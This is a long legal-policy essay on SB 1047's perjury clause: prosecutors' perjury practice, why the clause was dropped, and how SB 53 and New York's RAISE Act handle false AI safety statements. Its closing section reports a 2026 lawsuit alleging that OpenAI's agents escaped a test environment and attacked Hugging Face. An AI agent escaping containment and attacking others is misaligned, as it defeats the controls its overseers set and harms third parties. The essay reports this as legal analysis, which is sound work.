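Prosecutors have several reasons for not charging people who lie in court, and few of them apply to a document sent to a state agency. Richard Underwood, a law professor at the University of Kentucky, told the Associated Press that prosecutors trust cross-examination to bring out the truth and juries to spot liars. The district attorney of San Mateo County pointed out that a judge may already give a longer sentence to a defendant who seems to have lied, so a separate case may not be worth the effort. The district attorney of San Bernardino County said that victims of gangs and domestic violence sometimes lie because they fear for their lives, and questioned whether anyone should prosecute them.

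None of this would have helped an officer who lied to the Frontier Model Division. No opposing lawyer would have cross-examined the officer when the certification was filed, and no judge would have been setting a sentence for another crime that could be lengthened for the lie.

Prosecutors seem more willing to charge people who lie on forms, at least when the lie gets them public money. Barry Melton, a defense lawyer in Lake County, told the ABA Journal that most of the perjury cases he had handled involved welfare fraud, which he considered fairly straightforward compared with custody disputes. The Orange County District Attorney's *Grand Jury Unseals Indictments on Welfare Fraud and Perjury Charges* gives two typical examples from late 2016. One woman faced three counts of perjury for false aid applications, and another faced four. Each also faced one count of obtaining aid by misrepresentation.

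Perjury charges can involve small amounts of money. In a case from the 1970s that reached the Supreme Court of California, prosecutors accused a mother of omitting or understating earnings on her welfare forms. The errors led to an overpayment of a little more than $200. Prosecutors charged her with welfare fraud, and with perjury for signing one of the forms.

These cases are easier to prove because the questions on a welfare form have definite answers. An employer's payroll records, for example, can show whether an applicant had a job in March. The money is also a motive to lie. False statements of fact in an SB 1047 certification would have been easier to prove for the same reason, while statements about risk would have led to disputes more like the one over "domestic violence" in Lake County.

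Juries might also have had little sympathy for an officer who lied to hide a dangerous result so that the company could keep selling its model. According to the ABA Journal, jurors can be reluctant to convict people who lie to defend themselves, but less so when the lie is part of a fraud.

Welfare cases are a poor guide to how many AI executives would have faced charges. Counties handle huge numbers of welfare claims, and each false claim that succeeds costs public money. SB 1047 would have produced only a few certifications to check, so even unusually eager prosecutors would probably have gone most years without a case.

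### Can a rarely used law still be a threat?

Perjury cases are rare, which lowered the practical risk to someone who signed an SB 1047 certification. They are rare mainly because it is hard to prove that someone lied. That should also have reassured honest officers, since it is even harder to prove a lie against someone who told the truth.

But the rarity of perjury cases reflects prosecutors' choices, and prosecutors can change their minds. Lake County apparently went three decades without a perjury case. Then a district attorney got angry about one wrongful conviction, and within a year, with the law unchanged, a woman who had expected a month in jail was starting a sentence of nearly five years. She was guilty, so her case is no warning to the innocent, but it shows that people who lie under oath can't rely on prosecutors never charging perjury.

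A more serious objection is that if nearly everyone who lies escapes punishment, a prosecutor can choose the few people to charge for reasons unrelated to the lie. Dershowitz (1998), in *Testimony of Alan M. Dershowitz*, told Congress that false statements were among the most under-prosecuted and most selectively prosecuted crimes in the country. He quoted Underwood, who had written that prosecutors often used perjury law for revenge, for political ends, or to catch someone they could not easily convict of anything else. Dershowitz was arguing against the impeachment of President Clinton, so he had a reason to stress the point. But Underwood had published his view two years earlier, and told the Associated Press much the same in 2016.

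The most familiar perjury cases involve famous people. Mark Fuhrman, a detective in the O.J. Simpson murder case, pleaded no contest to perjury in 1996 for denying that he had used a racial slur. Federal prosecutors charged the baseball player Barry Bonds in 2007 with lying to a grand jury about performance-enhancing drugs. Simpson's former sister-in-law pressed for a perjury charge against him over his testimony in a later civil trial. Gerald Uelmen, who had helped defend Simpson, called this "the worst kind of selective prosecution", objecting that people wanted the charge only because they thought Simpson had got away with murder.

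A senior officer of a large AI company would have fitted this pattern well. If a covered model had contributed to thousands of deaths, the public would have wanted someone to blame, and the certification would have had a person's name on it. Brookings mentions the warning that an ambitious prosecutor could use perjury this way. The low number of perjury cases in ordinary years would have been little reassurance to an officer in that position.

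A prosecutor with bad motives still has to prove the crime. Mark Fuhrman had used the racial slur that he denied using under oath. The jury in Barry Bonds's case could not agree on the perjury charges, and an appeals court later threw out Bonds's only conviction, for obstruction of justice. Prominence can also protect people from prosecution. The Los Angeles district attorney had lost the Simpson murder trial, and critics thought he was avoiding a perjury case against Fuhrman because it would remind voters of the defeat.

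AI executives also sign tax returns, and those at public companies sign financial reports, so a prosecutor with a grudge already has documents to search for lies. SB 1047 would have added another, and it would have been tempting because it mixed plain facts with contestable judgments on a subject that frightens people. Even so, Brookings suggests that lying about a safety protocol might deserve criminal punishment, even if it were rarely enforced, because the possible harm is so great.

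A narrower oath could have largely met both concerns. If the bill had required officers to swear only to definite facts, such as which tests the company had run and their results, a hostile prosecutor would have had much less to argue about, and an officer who hid a dangerous result would still have faced a felony charge.

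## Why was the perjury clause removed, and did the claims stop?

Senator Wiener removed the perjury clause in August 2024, in a package of amendments meant to reduce the AI industry's opposition. Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz had objected to it in writing in the weeks before. The main letters against the amended bill did not mention jail, but Chau kept saying that the earlier text had threatened it.

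### The committee's decision on 15 August

The Assembly Appropriations Committee had put SB 1047 on its "suspense file", a list of bills that it holds back and decides together in one hearing. At the hearing on 15 August, its chair, Buffy Wicks, read out the results for more than 300 bills. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), she announced in two sentences that SB 1047 would pass with "author's amendments" to its reporting and auditing requirements and to CalCompute.

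Wicks did not mention perjury. She may have considered it part of reporting, since the certification was a report to the state. But she did announce that the author's amendments to a bill on storing firearms would eliminate criminal penalties, so she didn't always consider such a change too small to mention.

"Author's amendments" meant that the changes were formally Wiener's own. He may still have made them under pressure, because a bill that the committee holds back usually dies, and authors often accept changes to avoid that. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Suspense File* (2024), which gives the committee's published results, lists only "Do pass as amended", the same phrase it uses for bills that the committee itself had changed.

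Saving money is an unlikely reason for dropping the perjury clause, although Wicks opened the hearing by warning that the state's budget was tight. Abolishing the Frontier Model Division would have saved millions of dollars a year, but the committee's analysis had not listed any jail costs.

Wiener announced the amendments in a press release the same day, and Calvin published a longer overview, but the amended text was not yet available. Wicks said it would be online on Monday, and LegiScan dates it to that day, 19 August. For four days, the public had to rely on descriptions from the bill's supporters.

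Those descriptions were right about perjury. The digest in the California Legislature's final text no longer contains the sentence about expanding the crime of perjury. It mentions only civil lawsuits and a "statement of compliance" sent to the Attorney General.

### Who asked for the change?

Anthropic asked for the perjury language to be removed in a letter to Wicks on 23 July, copied to Wiener. Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if Wiener made six main changes, such as abolishing the Frontier Model Division, and nine that the company called minor. The third minor change was to remove "mentions of criminal penalties or legal terms like 'perjury'", which the company thought were not essential to the bill's main aims. It wrote nothing else on the subject.

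Anthropic did not claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Its proposal would still have let the state act against a company for "materially false statements" about its safety protocol, even if nobody had been harmed, and would have given legal protection to employees who reported such statements.

One of the company's main requests, abolishing the Frontier Model Division, would have affected the perjury clause anyway. Developers were to send their sworn certifications to the Division, so once Wiener agreed to abolish it, he had to rewrite the filing requirements, whatever he thought about perjury.

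Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the other written request, in its letter of 2 August. Its lawyers argued that a sworn statement of risk would discourage AI development, and urged Wiener to "seriously reconsider this provision". But the firm also argued that the whole bill was unconstitutional and unnecessary, so Wiener could hardly have expected to win its support by removing one clause, whereas he had a real chance of winning Anthropic's.

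Not every opponent raised perjury. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener on 7 August without mentioning the sworn certification (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She objected that the science of AI safety was immature, that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers, and that it would discourage companies from releasing open-source models.

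The best evidence of Anthropic's influence is how many of its other requests Wiener met at the same time:

| Anthropic's request in July | Result in August |
|---|---|
| Remove references to perjury and criminal penalties | Done |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, with some of its powers moved to another agency |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Done |
| Cover fine-tuned models only above $10 million, or 10 percent of the original model's cost if that is higher | Done, using the $10 million figure alone |
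| Limit lawsuits before any harm occurs | Partly done |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | Refused; the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Remove identity checks on customers of large computing clusters | Refused |

In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the result as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company now thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but was not certain. Its remaining concerns did not include perjury.

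ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported that Wiener had adopted some of Anthropic's suggestions, and mentioned the removal of the perjury clause in the next sentence. Crouse (2024), in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, quotes Wiener as saying he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from the company. This doesn't prove that Anthropic's request was the deciding reason for the removal, since other critics had complained about the clause for longer and much more loudly, though Wiener probably had the most to gain from granting Anthropic's request.

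### How each side explained it

In his press release, Wiener gave two reasons for removing the clause: opponents had "misrepresented this provision", and a civil penalty would be enough to deter people from lying to the government. The first reason is political and the second is about enforcement, and neither is an admission that the clause was unfair.

Wiener also announced in the press release that he was replacing "criminal penalties for perjury" and that the bill "now" had no criminal penalties. This implies that the earlier text did have them, so he was acknowledging that the criminal liability claim had been true.

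Ten days earlier, he had told Lawfare that it was "absolutely false" that the bill would send developers to prison. Someone who had heard only that interview would have thought the bill had no criminal penalties to remove.

Calvin drew less attention to the change, listing "Elimination of penalty of perjury" second in an overview of 19 amendments. He wrote that the amendments together addressed stakeholders' concerns, but gave no separate reason for this one. Most of them eased the bill's demands, but some added to them. For example, developers would have had to publish their safety protocols, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important in a report would have faced civil penalties.

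Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test* described the amendments as "designed to calm industry critics". *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*, in the trade publication Campus Technology, linked the removal to concerns about "the potential misuse of criminal penalties". Those concerns are about what prosecutors might do with the clause even if everyone understands it correctly, whereas Wiener blamed critics for misrepresenting it.

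Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, listed the removal of the perjury penalty among the amendments and wrote that the bill's basic framework was still intact. Crouse noted that the statements replacing the sworn filings carried less legal weight.

### Did the removal prove the critics right?

Chau wrote in *From the New World* that the earlier bill would have put researchers at risk of arrest for releasing open models, and that Wiener had at first denied it. He saw the amendment as an admission that the risk had been real.

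The earlier text had never made publishing a model a crime, so removing the perjury clause was not an admission that it had. Legislators also drop clauses because they are unpopular, and false claims can make a clause unpopular. This probably happened with another change in the same package of amendments. Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" after critics complained that developers would have to prove their models safe, although the bill expressly did not require certainty. Brookings concluded in September that this misrepresentation "likely played a role" in the change.

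Brookings also wrote more generally that the bill had been modified to accommodate opposition that came partly from misconceptions. It discussed perjury as one of the four most significant misrepresentations, but did not say outright that misreading the perjury clause had caused its removal. Given Wiener's own explanation, the misreading very probably contributed.

The more careful critics have more reason to feel vindicated. Anthropic supported the bill's aims and had more practical experience of safety protocols than almost anyone else. It told Wicks that its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy. Even so, it said, applying the policy to a product launch had "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic used this to argue against detailed regulation in general, but it also supports the complaint that an officer might honestly struggle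 to tell whether a company had complied, which is a good reason to hesitate before asking anyone to swear to it.

Others saw the removal as a minor concession. Anthropic had called the request minor, and Brookings thought the change "might not make much difference" because perjury convictions are so rare. Brookings considered the new limit on the Attorney General's power to sue before a catastrophe the most significant amendment. If the perjury clause mattered so little, its opponents had little reason to be so alarmed by it.

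Convictions are an incomplete measure of the clause's effect, though. The clause might have had most of its effect on officers nobody would have prosecuted, by making them check more carefully before they signed. A company fine is less likely to have that effect. Wiener had not treated the clause as trivial either, since he had extended it in April to developers who claimed no exemption and defended it at length in July.

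Wiener seems to have dropped the clause because defending it took too much effort, even though it was defensible. It would rarely have led to a prosecution, but discussions of it tended to start with the word "jail", and rebuttals had to explain the law of perjury. Anthropic made a similar criticism of the whole bill in its August letter, where it argued that SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters had realized only "very late in the process" how much harm unnecessary burdens could do.

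### What opponents said afterwards

Chau acknowledged that the bill had "genuinely improved in some ways, most notably when it comes to criminal liability". He now complained instead that it would fine researchers enough to bankrupt "any individual or small company", though the bill would have covered hardly any individuals or small companies. He also wrote that Wiener would have made the changes in April if he had been sincere, but in April Wiener had made the penalty of perjury much broader.

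Chau had therefore corrected his account of the current bill but not of the old one. He is the clearest example of someone who repeated a version of the jail claim after the amendment, and even he made it only about the old bill.

Other prominent opponents did not mention perjury. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two members of Congress from California, told the Speaker of the Assembly that Wiener had made "great improvements", such as the new requirement for public reporting. They still opposed the bill, mainly because they thought it lacked a basis in evidence and would harm open-source development. Lofgren had not raised perjury before the amendment either, so leaving it out was not a change of position.

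In late August, NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and seven other groups sent Newsom a joint letter asking him to veto the bill. They accepted that its supporters had made several amendments "in good faith", but argued that it still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Two of the groups had earlier raised concerns about the perjury clause. Chamber of Progress had warned of perjury charges for failures of imagination, and Chris Lengerich, the founder of Context Fund, had worried about juries judging old forecasts. Neither warning appears in the letter.

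The complaint behind the misuse claim persisted. The eight groups quoted members of Congress who thought it unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products". The bill did not require complete control. But without the threat of jail, the argument was about how much civil responsibility a developer should bear for other people's actions, and the bill did raise that question.

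Some older statements stayed in circulation. Campus Technology reported on 19 August that the criminal penalties had been removed, then quoted Midha's June criticism of the bill without saying that he was discussing an earlier version. The quoted passages did not mention jail. In August 2026, the introduction to Midha's interview on Andreessen Horowitz's website still contained the line about misrepresentation landing a developer "in jail for perjury", with no note about the amendment or the veto. The page carries its original date, and leaving it up is different from making the claim again, but a reader who found it in a search could easily think that the bill still contained the clause when it was vetoed.

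Newsom's veto message gave the critics no support on this point. He did not mention perjury, and he showed no general dislike of harsh punishment. He wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", without specifying whether he meant developers or the people who misuse their models. But the perjury clause was removed before the bill reached him, so his message cannot show what he would have thought of it.

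## How did the final bill and later AI laws treat false safety statements?

The final version of SB 1047 had no criminal penalties of its own, but an officer who knowingly sent the state a false safety statement might still have committed a felony under an older California law. Two later laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, rely on fines against companies. They are stricter than the perjury clause in one respect, because a company can be fined for a statement it honestly believed.

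### The statement of compliance

The August amendments kept most of the July certification's contents. The California Legislature's final text still required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign a yearly statement that the company had met its safety duties. The statement would go to the Attorney General because the Frontier Model Division had been eliminated.

The officer still had to describe how they had verified compliance and assess the risk that the safety protocol would fall short. The July text had required the officer to give the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms a model might cause. The final text required "an assessment" of them, which made it clearer that the officer was giving a judgment.

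A company also had to file a statement within 30 days of first using or releasing a model. The July text was vague about this filing, but the final text required the same signed statement as the yearly one. The 30 days also began earlier for some companies, because the final text counted internal use for anything beyond training, testing or legal compliance.

### What could the state have done about a false statement?

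The civil penalty could have been less effective than Wiener suggested. He had said it would be enough to deter people from lying to the government, but the same amendments limited the large fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

A false document seldom causes harm or poses an imminent threat by itself. If an officer had described tests that never took place, and the model turned out to be harmless, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order a correction but probably could not have won a fine. If the model was dangerous, the state might have argued that hiding the danger was an imminent threat.

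Another clause in the final text barred developers from making "false or materially misleading statements" about their safety protocols, but only if the statements also violated the state's competition laws or some other state law, so nearly everything it banned was already illegal. The competition laws it cited include the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits fraudulent business practices and lets the state seek up to $2,500 per violation.

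The bill was tougher on auditors, who could have owed a civil penalty for knowingly misrepresenting something important even if nobody was harmed. The penalty was apparently up to $50,000 for a first violation, although a drafting error tied that figure to the section on computing clusters.

### Could lying to the state still have been a crime?

Calvin wrote that the amended bill "imposes no new criminal liability" and that the statements would "conform with existing law on the submission of false documents to a public agency". He did not name that law, but the most likely candidate is section 115 of the Penal Code, which makes it a felony to knowingly offer a "false or forged instrument" for filing in a public office, if the law would allow someone to file a genuine one. The maximum sentence is three years.

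It is not certain that a statement of compliance would count as an "instrument" under section 115, which prosecutors often use against people who file forged property deeds. Some older decisions limited the word to documents that transfer property or create a debt or duty. Later courts read it more broadly. In *People v. Powers* (2004), the California Court of Appeal applied section 115 to false fishing records filed with the state's Department of Fish and Game. That is a fairly close parallel, since the law required a business to report on its own activities to a state agency.

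A defense lawyer could also have pointed out that SB 1047 required developers to "submit" the statement, while section 115 covers documents that people file, register or record. I doubt this would have helped much, because the Attorney General would presumably have kept the statements as official records.

Another possible defense, based on *People v. Murphy* (2011), would probably not have protected an AI company's officer. In that case, the California Supreme Court overturned a section 115 conviction for falsely reporting a stolen vehicle. The court held that prosecutors could not use the more general felony because the Legislature had already made such reports a misdemeanor. SB 1047 created no lesser crime for false statements, and its final text expressly preserved duties and remedies under other laws.

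A prosecutor would therefore have had a reasonable, though untested, case against an officer who knowingly filed invented test results. Wiener was right that the amended bill contained no criminal penalties, but readers of his press release alone might have concluded that lying in the statement could no longer be a crime. Calvin's phrase "no new criminal liability" was more careful, because section 115 was already law. But the bill would have created a new document in which a person could commit that crime, much as earlier versions had with perjury.

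The amendment still removed perjury as a possible charge against officers, who could have faced charges under both perjury law and section 115 for the sworn certifications. It also removed the risk under section 125 for officers who knew they didn't know whether the statement was true, because section 115 requires the person to know that the document is false.

### SB 53 and honest mistakes

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener also wrote SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but does not require any officer to sign a statement of compliance, sworn or unsworn.

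SB 53 bars "frontier developers" from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. "Large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, also may not make such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

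The ban also applies outside official filings, so a blog post could violate it. The Attorney General can seek penalties only from large developers, up to $1 million per violation depending on how serious it is.

SB 53 makes an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A company must meet both conditions, so sincerity alone is not enough. Sincerity would have been a complete defense to perjury, even for an officer whose belief was unreasonable.

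The ban and its exception entered the bill in the Assembly. The Senate had passed a much narrower SB 53, which dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute. In June 2025, a group of experts Newsom had convened after his veto recommended that AI developers disclose more about safety. Wiener added the disclosure duties the next month, and the text the Legislature passed in September included the exception. Without the exception, a company might have owed a fine for any important safety claim that proved false, because the ban does not require the company to have known the claim was false.

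### New York's RAISE Act

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a rule closer to perjury. According to the National Law Review, it applied only to developers who "knowingly" put false or seriously misleading statements in the documents the Act required, or knowingly misled readers by omission. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

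*New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes New York's revised law as closely tracking SB 53, with a few important differences. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the ban on false or misleading statements now covers all frontier developers. The ban appears to follow California's wording, including the good-faith exception. If so, the state would no longer have to prove that a company knew its statement was false.

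Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut a company's maximum fines by 90 percent. The limit is now $1 million instead of $10 million for a first violation, and $3 million instead of $30 million after that.

New York also has a general law against false filings. A person who gives a public office a document they know contains a false statement, expecting the office to file it, commits a misdemeanor, or a felony if they intend to defraud the state. An employee who lied in a safety incident report could therefore face a criminal charge even though the RAISE Act's own penalties are civil.

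### The four rules compared

| Rule | Who is liable | State of mind required | Good-faith protection | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 perjury clause, July 2024 | The person who signed | Knowing the statement is false, or being aware of not knowing whether it is true | An honest belief is a defense, even if unreasonable | 4 years in jail |
| SB 1047, final text | The developer | None specified for the statement of compliance | None specified | 10 percent of the training compute cost, then 30 percent, but only after harm or an imminent threat |
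| SB 53 | The developer; fines for large ones only | None specified | The statement must be both in good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The developer | Apparently the same as SB 53 | Apparently the same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |

The final SB 1047 had the largest fines, but they would seldom have applied to a false statement alone.

### An overconfident safety assessment

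Suppose a large developer publishes a report stating that its new model "cannot help anyone build a biological weapon". The staff believe this, but they ran only a few short tests, all in English. Six months later, outside researchers find that the model gives substantial help in other languages, though nobody has been hurt.

Under the July text of SB 1047, publishing the report would not have been perjury, because nobody swore to it. The chief technology officer could also have repeated the claim in the annual certification without committing perjury, as long as the officer believed it. But an officer who realized that the tests were too limited to show whether the claim was true would have risked perjury by using the word "cannot" in the certification.

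Under the final text, the company might have failed to take reasonable care in its testing, but it would have owed a fine only if a court decided that the failure posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could have asked for an injunction to stop the company from offering the model until it had better safeguards.

SB 53 is the harshest of the California rules for this company. The claim was false and concerned a catastrophic risk. The staff made it in good faith, but a court could easily find it unreasonable to write "cannot" after only a few tests in English. The company could then owe up to $1 million. It could have avoided the problem by writing, truthfully, that limited tests in English had found no significant help.

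From January 2027, the RAISE Act would probably lead to the same result in New York, with a fine of up to $3 million if the company had broken the law before.

If the staff had instead already seen the model give dangerous help, an officer who repeated the claim to the state would very likely have committed perjury under the July text and might have violated section 115 under the final text. SB 53's exception would not protect the company, but the maximum fine would still be $1 million, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

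### Has anyone enforced these rules?

No public case under any of these false-statement rules seems to have emerged by early December 2026. SB 1047 never became law, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Only SB 53 is in force, and it has been for eleven months. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Department of Justice announced that the state was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law.

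Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, partly over allegedly misleading safety statements. The case concerns an incident that July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while missing or ignoring signs that agents had already escaped, and that it broke its internal policies.

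These allegations resemble what SB 53 prohibits, but the suit appears to rest on older, more general laws. Its caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute. A summary in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, lists the allegedly false safety statements among the claims under the Unfair Competition Law. The false-statement clause in the final SB 1047 would have relied on that law, among others.

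Bonta may have had practical reasons for this choice. SB 53 covers false statements about catastrophic risk, and a promise about the security of a test environment might not qualify. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials had already concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can win by showing that a company's statements were likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed them.

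The penalties also differ. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, along with any profits from the alleged misconduct. The fine is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person a company misled.

Bonta's suit against OpenAI is civil, so the company could lose without anyone going to jail. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In August, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).
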